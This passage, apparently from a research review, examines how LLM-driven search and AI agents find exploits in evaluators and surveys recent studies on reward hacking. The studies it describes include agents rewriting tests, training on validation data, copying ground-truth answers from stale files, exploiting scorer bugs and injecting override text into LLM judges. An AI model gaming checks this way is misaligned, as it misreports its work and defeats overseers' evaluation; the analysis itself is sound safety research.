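### Evolution against repeated sampling

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compares the legitimate performance of established optimizers and two much simpler methods on equal budgets. Independent sampling sends the same prompt to the model many times and keeps the best program. Sequential sampling generates a batch of programs, shows the model a random selection of those that ran without errors, and asks for another batch. It uses scores only to pick the winner at the end, so they don't affect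 which earlier programs the model sees.

With a budget of $20 per problem, independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of nine mathematical problems taken from the AlphaEvolve paper, and sequential sampling did so on six. Both methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten difficult optimization tasks, with 50 programs per task. Independent sampling matched or beat AIDE, an optimizer designed for machine-learning competitions, on only two of ten such competitions, but sequential sampling did so on six.

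The mathematical comparison has two weaknesses. ShinkaEvolve ran only once per problem because of the cost. It also sent some of its calls to cheaper Gemini models, while the simple methods always used Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the methods did not use quite the same inner model. But Li's study of equation discovery, in which every method used the same model, also found almost no benefit from showing the model the best earlier attempts.

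Gideoni and colleagues also tested searches for agent designs. Each candidate was an arrangement of calls to a small language model, GPT-4.1 nano, for answering questions from the AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students. The search used the 2024 questions and the final test used the 2025 ones. Accuracy dropped by more than 10 percent from the 2024 questions to the 2025 ones for two evolutionary optimizers and for independent sampling. It dropped by only about 5 percent for a hand-written design that asks the model the same question several times and takes the most common answer. The 2025 questions were therefore probably a little harder, and the rest of the drop seems to come from selecting designs that were lucky on the 2024 questions, which is one kind of gaming.

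When the researchers evaluated the winning designs ten times instead of three, even the scores on the 2024 questions fell. ShinkaEvolve's design then had a 49 percent chance of beating the one from independent sampling. Lucky scores can therefore arise without evolutionary search.

None of these experiments counted exploits of a real flaw, and there are arguments for and against applying their results to that case. If a single candidate can contain the whole exploit, independent sampling should do as well as evolution. Gideoni and colleagues also found that the definition of the problem limits the results more than the search method does. When they rewrote one problem so that its verifier accepted a larger class of functions, every method improved its bound from 0.3521 to 0.3482, where lower is better. A flaw in the evaluator similarly enlarges the set of accepted answers, so any method with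 enough attempts should find it.

However, evolution has an advantage when an exploit has several parts that each earn credit, or when the inner model copies from earlier high-scoring programs, as probably happened with the language-model oracle that AlphaEvolve's programs evolved to question. A search with a budget as small as those in the optimization tasks could also easily miss a rare exploit. At CacheCraft's estimated rate of 0.0009, there is less than a 5 percent chance that any of 50 programs would contain the missing slice.

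### The same rules under four optimizers

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026), a study of loopholes in regulations, comes closest to a sampling comparison that counts exploits. It uses SocioHack, a set of 72 simulated rule systems. The inner model's prompt contains the rules, a role such as airline passenger, and the scoring rubric, but doesn't mention loopholes. The model writes a plan to get a high score, and a second language model translates the plan into actions and works out the score from hidden dynamics.

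In 32 of the environments, the rules are real regulations from which the researchers removed later amendments. The measure is recall, the share of those amendments whose loophole at least one plan exploits. Another 20 have planted loopholes in realistic invented institutions, and the last 20 have the same loopholes rewritten into fantasy settings such as magical academies.

Liu and colleagues tested one open model, Qwen3-30B, under four methods, each with a budget of 60 plans per environment. Plain sampling draws all 60 plans from one prompt. Iterative prompting adds rules after each round that close the loopholes found so far. EvoPrompt, an evolutionary method, keeps the highest-scoring plans and has the model combine and alter them. Reinforcement learning also closes loopholes as it goes, and it adjusts the model's weights towards plans that scored well. The last column of the table averages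 the three sets, weighted by the number of environments in each.

| Method | Real regulations | Planted, realistic | Planted, fantasy | All 72 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 53.8% | 44.2% | 60.6% | 53.0% |
| Iterative prompting | 42.8% | 46.5% | 50.9% | 46.1% |
| Evolutionary search | 53.4% | 52.4% | 59.5% | 54.8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 61.3% | 52.0% | 52.1% | 56.1% |

Liu and colleagues emphasize the first column, where reinforcement learning leads by 7.5 points. Across all 72 environments, it leads plain sampling by about 3 points, and on the fantasy set plain sampling does best. Evolutionary search and plain sampling score almost the same on the real regulations, as one would expect from Gideoni and colleagues' results for legitimate gains.

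So the model could find most of the loopholes without any search. On the real regulations, 84 percent of the strategies that plain sampling found matched a loophole that regulators later closed. Memory may have helped, because the model could have read about those loopholes in training. But it did no worse on the fantasy set, where the names and institutions gave it nothing to remember, so it seems able to work out loopholes from the text of the rules.

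Reinforcement learning is an awkward stand-in for an outer search because it also changes the inner model. After training only on the real regulations, the best saved version of the model found over 15 points more loopholes in the two planted sets than models trained directly on those sets. The model seems to have learned something general about finding loopholes.

Liu and colleagues also varied the model. Four other open models, trained with the same reinforcement-learning procedure, each found between 46 and 52 percent of the loopholes in the real regulations. Qwen3-30B found more than any of them through plain sampling, without reinforcement learning, so the choice of model mattered more here than whether it was trained this way. Model size was a poor predictor of performance, since a model with 4 billion parameters did as well as one with 9 billion.

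In a fifth condition, the researchers asked the model outright to hack the system and write a strategy that used a loophole. They used this condition only to measure refusals, so it has no recall figure to compare with the others. The model often refused the direct request but almost never refused when the prompt asked only for a high score.

Even with a recall figure, the gap between asking and searching would be hard to interpret. A direct request supplies the intention to exploit, which is the thing in dispute between the two explanations, and it provokes refusals that a search never meets. The comparison could still be informative about what the model knows. If a fully cooperative model could not name a loophole that a search with the same model found, that would suggest the search had contributed something the model couldn't produce by reasoning about the rules. Plain sampling is the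 better baseline for the effect of search, because its prompt asks for the same thing as the search does.

It is unclear whether the model represented its plans as exploits. When Liu and colleagues asked it to review the loopholes that reinforcement learning had found, it flagged only 37 percent as exploitative. The plans are targeted in the sense that they use knowledge of the evaluator, since the model had read the rules and the rubric. For most of them, though, there is no sign that the model distinguished between following the rules cleverly and defeating their purpose.

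SocioHack's exploits also differ from those in program search. Each plan is a paragraph of text, so a single attempt can contain a complete exploit, and one plan for airline tickets covered nine of the ten loopholes on the list. SocioHack therefore gives little evidence of what a search can assemble from parts. A language model also judged which plans matched which amendments, although it agreed with human annotators on 93 of 100 sampled pairs.

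### A model that runs the search

In ReASearch, the system in which one agent makes all the search decisions, Li and colleagues found a case where the model noticed its own overfitting. The agent was writing a prompt to help a smaller model with AIME questions. As it kept adding mathematical tips, accuracy on the training questions rose from 60 to 66.7 percent, but the prompt scored 50.2 percent on the validation questions, slightly below the starting prompt's 51.1 percent. The agent wrote in its notes that such additions hurt on new questions even when they help in training, and it spent the rest of the run simplifying the prompt.

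After 16 candidates, the agent used that lesson to write a prompt that combined the strengths of its best training prompt with a few fixes and left out the additions it blamed for the overfitting. The agent never validated this prompt, but it scored higher on the test than the prompt with the best validation score.

The result is weak evidence. The test consisted of 30 questions with five answers each, so the gap of 2.7 points is four answers out of 150. If the answers are treated as independent, the standard error of the gap is about 6 points. Li and colleagues' experiments with removing the agent's memory, meaning its notes and its record of earlier candidates, are more convincing. Without memory, accuracy fell by 2.7 points on the AIME questions and from 53.3 to 48.1 percent on a set of command-line tasks. This suggests that remembering why earlier candidates failed helps, though the loss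 could have causes other than overfitting.

The same paper compares the legitimate performance of two models, each run with two methods: AdaEvolve, a conventional outer search, and ReASearch. The test was ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles in which a program has to infer a rule from a few examples and apply it to a new case. The figures are accuracy on the new cases.

| | Conventional search | Agent runs the search |
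|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5.0% | 11.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.5% | 50.0% |

Letting GPT-5 run the search adds 6.7 percentage points, and replacing GPT-5 with Claude under the conventional search adds 7.5. Letting Claude run the search would give 19.2 percent if these effects added and about 29 percent if they multiplied. The actual figure was 50 percent, so the two factors reinforce each other on either assumption.

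The puzzles also give a rough check on whether a search overfits less when an agent runs it. With the conventional search, Claude's programs got 21.9 percent right on the examples and 12.5 percent on the new cases, so their accuracy on new cases was about 57 percent of their accuracy on the examples. When Claude ran the search, the figures were 85 and 50 percent, a ratio of about 59 percent. For GPT-5, the ratio rose from 24 percent with the conventional search to 33 percent when GPT-5 ran it. Overfitting depended more on the model than on whether an agent ran the search, at least on these puzzles.

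A capable model can reduce blind overfitting by estimating whether a gain is likely to last, which requires predicting where the validation score and the real goal will diverge. The model could also use that prediction to find misleading gains instead of avoiding them.

### The empty cell

The studies measure exploit rates for three of the four combinations of model capability and search, but no single experiment covers all three. SocioHack gives rates for a mid-sized open model with and without search. EvilGenie and ImpossibleBench give rates for more capable models without search. None of the studies measures a capable model inside an outer search, on tasks where its exploit rate without the search is known. Some of the case reports describe a capable model inside a search, such as o3 rewriting the NanoGPT training program, but they don't count how often exploits occurred or measure how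 often the same model writes them on its own.

ImpossibleBench would be a good place to fill this gap, because every pass is an exploit and no judge is needed. The one-off contest problems would work better than the one-off bug-fixing tasks. GPT-5 already cheats on 76 percent of the bug-fixing tasks without a search, so a search could add at most 24 points, but it cheats on only 2.9 percent of the contest problems, which leaves plenty of room for an increase. An experimenter could run GPT-5 and a weaker model with one attempt, with 100 independent attempts, and with 100 attempts in an evolutionary loop that scores programs by the number of tests they pass. The independent attempts would show whether the 2.9 percent is a small risk on every task or a large one on three of them. The loop would reward legitimate progress until only the altered test still failed, and any gain after that would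 have to be an exploit.

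## Experiments that narrow what the search learns from the evaluator

Besides removing the search or changing the model, an experimenter can limit what the model learns about the evaluator. This should make exploits rarer only if the model is aiming at the evaluator. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) used such a limit to help explain why machine-learning gains mostly hold up on new test sets, even though researchers reuse the same benchmarks for years, which ought to make them overfit. Bertran and colleagues suspected that successful methods are simple enough to describe in a few words, which leaves little room for information about particular test examples.

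### Two bottlenecks

Their *explorer* is a Claude Opus agent that edits a training script, trains a model on the training data, and gets feedback from a separate validation set. It keeps changes that improve the result and reverts the others. The eight tasks included predicting income from census data, classifying images and training a small language model. The validation sets had between 5,000 and 50,000 examples, or 5 million tokens for the language model. The researchers reserved another set of the same size, the holdout, for separate evaluation.

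One experiment limits how much information comes out of the search. Each time the explorer reaches a new best result, another agent reads the record of the run and summarizes the winning strategy in at most 32 or 64 tokens. A fresh agent, the *reproducer*, must then rebuild the model from the summary and the training data. It can't see the validation set or the explorer's code, and it is told not to tune anything. One 64-token summary, for a task of classifying sentences by sentiment, listed a standard pretrained language model, a learning rate, a batch size and a few other settings.

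The other experiment limits the feedback the search receives. After each attempt, the explorer gets one bit showing whether the attempt beat the best so far, instead of a score. Bertran and colleagues call this the ladder mechanism, after a 2015 leaderboard design by Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt that released rounded scores.

### How much overfitting a short description allows

The mathematical argument starts by counting the models that could have come out of the search. Suppose there are only $M$ of them, and that someone could have listed them all before looking at the validation set. Each model's validation score is probably close to its true average. If $M$ isn't too large, all the scores are probably close at once, so it doesn't matter how the search chose among the models. With $n$ validation examples and an error between 0 and 1 on each, the gap for every model is at most

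$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2M/\delta)}{2n}}$$

except with probability $\delta$. Because $M$ is inside a logarithm, what counts is the description length, which is the number of bits needed to pick out one of the $M$ models.

The ladder makes $M$ easy to count. The explorer's behaviour depends only on the training data, on random choices unrelated to the validation set, and on the bits it has received, so each possible string of bits leads to one model. The first attempt always counts as an improvement, because there is nothing to beat. If the explorer has $T$ attempts, the other $j-1$ improvements on the way to the $j$-th checkpoint can fall anywhere among the remaining $T-1$ attempts. That gives the number of possible strings, $N_j$, and the width of the guarantee, $\varepsilon_j$:

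$$N_j = \binom{T-1}{j-1}, \qquad \varepsilon_j = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N_j/\delta_j)}{2n}}$$

Here $\delta_j$ is the checkpoint's share of the total probability of failure. Bertran and colleagues allowed 50 attempts and 7 improvements and accepted a 5 percent chance of failure, split evenly among the checkpoints, so $\delta_j$ is about 0.007. With 5,000 examples, the first checkpoint has only one possible string, and the width is about 2.4 percentage points. The seventh has about 14 million possible strings, but the width only doubles, to 4.7 points.

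The guarantee holds only if the researcher fixes both limits before the run. For classification tasks, a sharper version of the calculation gave widths of 0.6 to 2.5 points, and the actual gaps between validation and holdout scores were 0.0 to 1.9 points.

The same formula gives a much weaker guarantee for richer feedback. A score on 5,000 examples can take 5,001 values, so 50 scores can convey about 600 bits, which raises the width to about 21 points. For a 32-token summary, the width is about 20 points if the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that this bound is loose, since it treats every string of tokens as equally likely while the summaries draw on a small set of technical terms. It also covers only the reproducer's model, so the evidence that the explorer didn't overfit is empirical.

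One-bit feedback gives no protection without the limit on improvements. The worst-case loop climbed from 70 to 90 percent by changing one test answer at a time, and the only feedback it required was whether the score had gone up, which the ladder reveals. That took 40 improvements. With a limit of seven, the first of which is the starting program, the loop could correct at most six of the 200 answers, a gain of 3 points.

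### Ordinary conditions

The search showed no overfitting when the explorer received numerical scores and a neutral prompt, which told it to try a range of approaches and choose among them by the metric. Validation and holdout results stayed close on all eight tasks, over runs of up to several hundred attempts.

With 32-token summaries, the reproducer matched the explorer at 38 of 41 checkpoints, meaning that its validation result was at most 5 percent worse in relative terms. Two of the failures were on ImageNet and one was on CIFAR-10, another set of labelled images. Summaries of 64 tokens gave the same total. On the six tasks where Bertran and colleagues tried an empty summary, the reproducer only got about as far as the explorer's first attempt, so the later gains depended on what the summary contained. For the language model, performance held at 16 tokens and fell sharply at 8, when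 the summary was too short to include the batch size and some details of the network.

On the holdout for every task, the explorer that received only one-bit feedback matched or slightly beat the one that received scores, with three runs of each.

This counts against large blind overfitting at these data sizes, but it is weak evidence about small amounts. At 70 percent accuracy, the 5 percent tolerance is 3.5 points. Picking the luckiest of 1,000 unrelated candidates on a 5,000-question test would add only about 2 points, so a reproducer could lose that whole gain and still pass. The comparison with the holdout is more sensitive, but the explorers had fewer than 1,000 attempts and their attempts were related, so there was little room for lucky gains.

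Many program searches use far smaller evaluators, and nothing in these experiments contradicts the overfitting that Pelleriti and colleagues found on contest problems.

Both bottlenecks also assume that the agent can get information about the validation set only through the channel the experimenter controls. A model that memorized a public benchmark in training has another source. Bertran and colleagues argue against this explanation because memorization would have let the explorers start near their best results, instead of improving over many attempts as they did, and would have kept the shortest summaries from failing. They concede that data collected after the model's training would be a better test.

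### Validation examples within reach

In a harder test, Bertran and colleagues let the explorer open individual validation examples, with their labels. They told it that its sole objective was to maximize the validation result and that past agents had done very well on the same task. This time, the validation result was more than 10 percent better than the holdout result, in relative terms, at 38 of 102 checkpoints.

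The explorers found that the easiest way to raise the score was to train on the validation data. Some fine-tuned a finished model on it, some mixed it into the training set, and some switched to it entirely for a second phase of training. Given a 128-token summary, the reproducers fell more than 5 percent short of the explorer at all 38 overfitted checkpoints. They also fell that far short at 6 of the other 64, a false positive rate of about 9 percent.

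The exploits look targeted, since an agent doesn't load the answers into its training set by accident. Their cause is harder to identify because the access and the prompt changed together. Five tasks also had smaller validation sets, down to 200 images in one case, and two of those had deliberately wrong labels. Neither the smaller sets nor the wrong labels were necessary, since the explorers also trained on validation data in the three tasks where only access and prompt differed from the main experiment.

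Two conditions are missing. One would give the explorer the validation examples with the neutral prompt, to test whether it exploits them without encouragement. The low cheating rates that Gabor and colleagues found on ordinary problems suggest that access alone may not be enough to cause cheating. The other would pair the aggressive prompt with scores only. It is also unclear whether the agents did anything wrong, since telling them to care only about the validation result comes close to asking for what they did.

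None of this separates search from model either, because one agent did the work of both.

### An exploit that fits in one sentence

The reproducers failed because they had no validation set to train on and their instructions told them to ignore any advice to do so. The exploits were easy to describe ("train on the validation set" is five words), but they depended on data that a 128-token summary couldn't contain.

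Exploiting faulty scoring code requires no data. The omission that Poudel and colleagues found in CacheCraft can be written as an instruction to return every position instead of the top *k*. A fresh agent could follow that instruction in one attempt, and the same evaluator would give its program the same score of 95.6. The exploit would pass the compression test at any summary length that Bertran and colleagues used.

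The bound would not catch it either, because it limits only the difference between a candidate's score on the validation examples and the average score that the same evaluator would give on endless new examples. A program that keeps the whole memory does well on all of them, so the difference is small even though the score is wrong. One-bit feedback does not prevent this, since the program only has to beat the best score so far once. The method detects memorized data but not faulty code.

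Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes similar exploits in practice. Nine Claude agents looked for ways to train a strong language model using a weaker one as its teacher, and a remote server scored their ideas. On mathematics tasks, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it skipped the teacher and told the strong model to pick that answer. On a coding task, where the model had to predict whether a program was correct, an agent realized it could run the program against some tests and read off the result. Either trick can be described in one sentence, and a new agent with the same materials could repeat it. Anthropic detected and disqualified these entries.

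These agents learned about the flaw from the task itself, which a remote server does not hide. Their exploits are also better evidence of targeting than those in the stress test, because nobody had placed the answers in front of the agents.

Even facts about particular test data are sometimes short. *Harmony Harness* (2026) describes an optimizer that evolves the scaffolding around a coding agent, using a search set of 30 security tasks. Some evolved versions contained rules that fitted only those tasks. One assumed that every task involved the same kind of memory error, reached through the same branch of the code, and another assumed that the bug was always a write outside the allotted memory. Rules like these would survive compression to a few tokens and still score well on the 30 tasks.

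This is consistent with the description-length argument, which needs a large validation set. With 30 tasks and a 5 percent chance that the bound fails, the formula gives a width of about 25 points even for a single description chosen before the search began. For a 32-token summary, the width exceeds 100 points, so the bound rules out nothing.

### Hiding tests, labels and error messages

Other researchers have more directly changed what the inner model can see of the evaluator. Zhong and colleagues gave models full access, read-only access, or no access to the tests in ImpossibleBench, where any program that passes must violate the task description. Hiding the tests cut the cheating rate on bug-fixing tasks to nearly zero, but it also hurt performance on the original, fair versions of the tasks, because models use tests to understand what a program should do.

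Making the tests read-only stopped models from rewriting them and restored honest performance. This helped most with Claude Opus 4.1, which had cheated mainly by rewriting tests. Models could still cheat in other ways, such as writing code that recognized a particular test.

Zhong and colleagues also varied the prompt separately from the access. On the conflicting bug-fixing tasks, a looser prompt raised GPT-5's cheating rate from 54 to 66 percent and Claude Opus 4.1's from 50 to 55 percent. Access therefore mattered more than the prompt here, though the prompt had a far larger effect on the contest problems. The stress test lacks this kind of separation, although the two studies concern different exploits.

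The near-zero rate is partly a product of the design. A model that can't see the altered tests has to guess what they require, and most of the few programs that passed blind seem to have done so by being more general than the description required. The result is good evidence that exploits tailored to particular expected outputs depend on access to the tests. It is not evidence about flaws that a search could find by chance, such as one that lets a sorting program pass by returning its input unchanged.

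*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that does include an outer search. The system, built mainly at Meta, evolves solutions to machine-learning competitions with Gemini 3.0 Pro as the inner model. In one version, the agents chose their own validation splits and reported their own scores. In the other, the orchestrator fixed the splits, hid the labels, computed every score itself, and chose the final submission on data the search had never used. The experiment measured percentile rank, roughly the share of human competitors a submission would have beaten.

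| Who computes the score | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| The agents, on their own splits | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| The orchestrator, on hidden fixed splits | 71.8 | 76.0 |

These are the figures in the paper's main table. Its text gives slightly smaller gains, of 13.0 and 18.4 points, from the hidden evaluation.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues think that most of the damage came from noise, not from agents cheating when they mark their own work. Agents that choose their own data splits sometimes get an easy one, and the search keeps the lucky result. They also saw bugs in an agent's evaluation code produce perfect validation scores, after which no correctly scored candidate could win and progress stopped. The inner model wrote the evaluator in that case, but the exploit was accidental and the search selected it blindly.

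To test for memorization, they compared choosing the final submission under the hidden protocol by its score on the data that had guided the search with choosing it by its score on data that had not. The results were nearly the same, and performance kept improving in both cases, so the search had not overfitted its own data much. That agrees with the neutral runs of Bertran and colleagues. But the experiment measured final performance and did not count exploits. The protocol also changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from hiding the labels and how much from using the same splits for everyone.

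A search can specialize to a benchmark using only its name and scores, without seeing any test examples. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had Claude agents train small language models to behave better. A separate evaluator scored the models, and the agents never saw a test example. The gains carried over to a benchmark the agents knew nothing about when they optimized several benchmarks together, but not when they optimized only one.

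An experimenter can also cut written feedback. In the system described in *AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026), each population of programs has its own long-running agent, which submits candidates to an evaluator it can't read. In an early run on an equation-discovery problem, a candidate found the training data using a file path from an error message. The researchers then withheld printed output and full error messages. When a candidate fails, the evaluator now returns only the type of error and its location, plus a short explanation if the evaluator itself rejected the program.

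The restriction also closes a second leak. A candidate runs where the hidden data are, so it could compute statistics about them and put the results in an error message. One message can reveal far more than the roughly 24 bits the ladder allows over a whole run.

Peng and colleagues repeated the affected runs under the new rule. In the final experiments, agents still tried to reach hidden data, both through their own analysis scripts and through candidate programs, but an audit of the records found no successful attempt. The attempts matter more than their failure, because a random edit would be unlikely to contain a working file path and the scores alone would not have revealed them. The incident shows that error messages can lead to an exploit, but not how much the restriction reduced agents' tendency to try, because the researchers did not set out to measure how often agents tried before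 and after the change. They also warn that the operating system does not enforce the boundary.

### Truthful against neutral feedback

The comparison that would test the two explanations most directly has a ready-made design, which its inventors use for another purpose. Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery*, want to know whether a research agent's result really depended on its experiments. First, they give fresh agents the same model, budget and starting information, withhold everything the original agent learned during its run, and count how many reach the same score by any method. On each of two data-analysis tasks, none of 96 did. With 99 percent confidence, that puts the chance of success per attempt below

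$$1 - 0.01^{1/96} \approx 4.7\%$$

Ning and colleagues then restart several copies of the agent from one frozen checkpoint. Half receive true measurements in response to their actions, and the other half receive neutral messages with no measurement. Even with true measurements, only 9 of 30 copies on one task and 16 of 30 on the other reached the original result, and the researchers classed both comparisons as inconclusive.

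For an exploit, the first step would estimate how often a model writes it without feedback. An exploit that many fresh agents produce comes from the task description or from training. If fresh agents almost never produce it, it came from luck or from something learned during the original run, and the second step could help tell which. If the copies that see true scores write the exploit much more often than the copies that see neutral messages, the model is using the feedback.

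The experimenter would have to count the first proposals after the checkpoint, before any new winners reach the prompts.

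## Whether an exploit survives a change of evaluator

An exploit *transfers* if it still raises the score when somebody changes the evaluator. Testing for transfer requires only the finished candidate and a different evaluator, whereas restarting an agent from a checkpoint, or hiding the evaluator from it, requires access to the whole system. Because the test is so easy to run, people may be tempted to use it to decide whether the search or the inner model was responsible.

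The argument for doing so has two premises:

1. Blind selection has only one evaluator's scores to go on, so it keeps exploits that fit that evaluator's peculiarities.
2. A model that understands how evaluators go wrong aims at weaknesses that many evaluators share.

If both are true, an exploit that survives a change of evaluator probably came from the model's understanding, and one that fails probably came from blind selection.

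Both premises are mistaken because how an exploit arose doesn't determine what it depends on. A program that returns its input unsorted gets top marks from every evaluator that measures only time, whether the model planned it or left out a line by mistake. Deliberate exploits also differ in how well they survive a change of test. The hard-coded 20250126 in EvilGenie was almost certainly deliberate, but that program would fail if someone rewrote the test to expect a different pair. GPT-5's object that compares equal to any string was just as deliberate, but it would pass many tests that GPT-5 had never seen.

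Transfer could still be weaker evidence if targeted exploits survived more often than accidental ones. Whether they do depends on what the experimenter changes.

### Four ways to change an evaluator

The smallest change to an evaluator is to draw new test items from the same source, such as fresh lists for the sorting program. A second programmer could also rewrite the test from the same description. If a language model does the scoring, a different model can replace it. The largest change is to measure the same goal differently, such as by asking readers whether a summary helped them instead of having a model grade it.

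The table shows how each change would affect three sources of a misleading score. A lucky draw means the test happened to contain items that suited the candidate.

| Change | Lucky draw of items | Bug in the evaluator's code | Bias shared by many judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| New items from the same source | Disappears | Survives, unless it depends on particular items | Survives |
| Second implementation of the same test | Survives | Disappears, unless the second programmer made the same mistake | Survives |
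| Different judging model | Survives | Survives if it lies outside the judge | Survives |
| Different measure of the same goal | Survives on the same items | Usually disappears | Disappears if no model does the judging |

Luck can also come from a noisy judge, and that kind disappears when anyone scores the candidate again. Luck with the questions remains as long as the questions stay the same. An experimenter who replaces only the judge may therefore see the score hold up and credit the model with insight, when the candidate just had an easy set of questions.

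The table is more useful for finding a flaw than for explaining whether the search process or the inner model found it. For example, CacheCraft's missing slice would survive new questions but not an evaluator that counts tokens, whether the inner model dropped the slice by accident or on purpose.

### New items

Two recent studies rescored prompts from GEPA, the optimizer that reads written feedback, on held-out tasks. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026) used GEPA on an agent that searches a fixed collection of articles and writes reports with citations. A wrong answer scored zero, and the reward for a correct one depended mostly on whether the citations existed, were relevant and supported the claims. Language models judged relevance and support.

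GEPA rewrote the agent's two system prompts based on the agent's work on 24 training tasks, then chose among the new versions by average reward on 24 validation tasks. The researchers then scored the original and winning prompts on 500 more tasks with the same reward. No topic appeared in more than one of the three sets.

The reward rose from 0.672 to 0.874 on the validation tasks but only from 0.702 to 0.781 on the 500 held-out tasks, so about 60 percent of the apparent gain disappeared. In two more runs with different random seeds, a validation gain of 0.290 shrank to 0.130, and one of 0.147 shrank to 0.112.

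The winning prompts contained an obvious possible exploit. By word count, 52 percent of one and 39 percent of the other consisted of training questions with their answers. Lumer and colleagues tested whether these answers helped by scoring the prompts on the same 24 training questions, where they should have helped most. The gain was 0.090, hardly more than on unrelated topics. The agent already got about 92 percent of those questions right with its original prompts, so the copied answers could add little, and some of them didn't match the official answers. They also can't have done much for the validation score, because the validation tasks covered different topics.

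Lumer and colleagues attribute the gap to picking a winner on a small, noisy test, an effect known as the optimizer's curse. A rough calculation supports them. Rewards on individual tasks have a standard deviation of about 0.29, so an average over 24 tasks has a standard error of about 0.06. The first run had seven prompts. If all were equally good and their errors were independent, the best scorer would look about 0.08 too good. The actual gap in that run was 0.12.

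The argument from transfer fits this case poorly. A model that had read the tasks produced the answer key, but the key did not raise the score on those tasks or on new ones. The part of the gain that failed to transfer seems to have come from luck, so that failure is weak evidence of what the model was trying to do.

The same study also varied the feedback given to the model that rewrote the prompts. In the standard version, the model received the result for each part of the reward and the judges' objections. In another version, it received only one overall number. On 120 held-out tasks, the detailed feedback led to a gain of 0.075 and the single number to a loss of 0.021. The gap between the validation gain and the held-out gain was also slightly smaller with detailed feedback, at 0.043 against 0.061. So at least here, telling the inner model more about the evaluator produced more real improvement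 without more gaming. There were only two runs per version, and the runs differed a lot.

*Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi, 2026) found weaker transfer. The study gave three optimizers the same budget to improve an agent on 12 hard command-line tasks, then tested the resulting agents on those 12 plus 10 new ones. GEPA, one of the three, raised the pass rate on the 12 tasks from 62.5 to 70.8 percent. On all 22, its agent passed 54.5 percent, compared with 56.8 percent for the untuned agent.

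The paper calls this negative transfer, but each agent had two trials per task, so the difference is one pass, 24 against 25 out of 44. The combined figure also includes the 12 tuned tasks. Without them, GEPA passed 7 of 20 trials on the new tasks and the untuned agent passed 10 of 20. (This subtraction assumes that the combined figure reuses the earlier trials. It reproduces the one figure for new tasks that the paper gives, 65 percent for a different optimizer.) The three-pass difference is about one standard error, so GEPA's changes may have done harm on new tasks or had no effect, but they almost certainly didn't help as much as on the tuned ones.

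This may be because the prompt grew from 5 lines to 103, mostly lessons filed under the names of individual tasks, with details that seemed to come straight from those tasks. Meta Harness, an optimizer that edits the agent's code, instead made general repairs, such as handling malformed commands better. By the same subtraction, its agent passed 14 of the 20 new trials. The third optimizer, which rejects any edit that breaks a task the agent could already solve, passed 13. It is a product of RELAI, the company where all three researchers work, so its lead elsewhere in the comparison deserves some caution.

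All three optimizers used GPT-5.5 to write their edits, so the difference between 7 passes and 14 presumably comes from the rest of the optimizer: what it let the model edit, what it showed the model, and which edits it kept. The new tasks also had a longer time limit than the old ones, so they were not quite a new sample from the same source.

### New judges

An exploit should transfer between judges if it relies on a bias that many of them share. Two older studies show that mechanical search can find such exploits and that careful design can miss them. Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024), in *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, looked for short phrases that would raise the grade of any text they were attached to. Their search repeatedly added whichever word from a list of English words raised the grades most. It used one small judging model and no information about why a word worked.

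The phrases also raised the grades from larger judges, which the search had never queried. Transfer was strong for conversations and mixed for summaries. Longer phrases sometimes worked less well on the largest judge, perhaps because they had begun to overfit to the small one. Judges that compared two texts were much harder to exploit than judges that gave a grade, so Raina and colleagues did not pursue transfer for comparative judges.

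In the other study, people designed the exploit. Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, wrote a fixed answer that ignored the question but beat a strong model's answers in most comparisons when GPT-4 was the judge. The answer imitated the layout of the judge's instructions, told the judge to ignore the outputs above, and then supplied a fake question with two empty answers, so that the judge tended to pick the first. Writing it took a detailed understanding of the evaluator. It almost never worked on two Llama 3 judges, possibly because they were worse at following instructions, including fake ones.

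Zheng and colleagues then used random search to optimize a prefix to the answer against each Llama judge. With the prefix, the fixed answer now won nearly every comparison, including on questions not used in the search. The exploit also worked when the search used only reworded versions of the judge's instructions and the test used the official ones. Changing the instructions this way is close to reimplementing the same test, but the judging model stayed the same, so the exploit may have depended more on that model than on the wording.

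These judges are old, and current ones may resist the same tricks, but newer work finds similar effects. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) reports that models trained against one judge passed that judge more often while their accuracy stayed flat, and that judges from other model families also accepted their errors. This kind of reinforcement learning is a blind process in the relevant sense if the model sees only the judge's verdicts.

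The same bias can be much stronger in one judge than in another. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, gave seven judges 14 kinds of worthless answer to mathematics problems, such as a lone opening brace. One judge accepted the brace on 63 percent of problems, while the model it was built from accepted it on 13 percent. Another judge, xVerify, accepted each of the 14 on at most 0.4 percent of problems.

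They then trained copies of the same small model against each judge. On hard problems, the model learned to submit worthless answers in all three runs against the first judge, in one of three against its parent, and in none against xVerify. The first judge was also more accurate than its parent on ordinary answers, at 97.9 percent against 93.3. So whether an exploit survived depended on how often the new judge accepted it, even though the starting model was the same and had not seen any judge's instructions.

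Deliberate exploits can be very specific to one evaluation setup. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes agents that copied the expected answers from earlier evaluation results that they found in their working folders. Across six sets of tasks, runs with this exploit scored 100 percent, while clean runs scored between 35.3 and 88.9 percent. One agent's recorded reasoning referred openly to the "ground truth". Deleting the old files would end this deliberate exploit, and under the argument from transfer that failure would count as a sign of blind selection.

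The same paper describes an edit that changed nothing of substance but scored well because its wording matched the judge's.

### A different measure of the same goal

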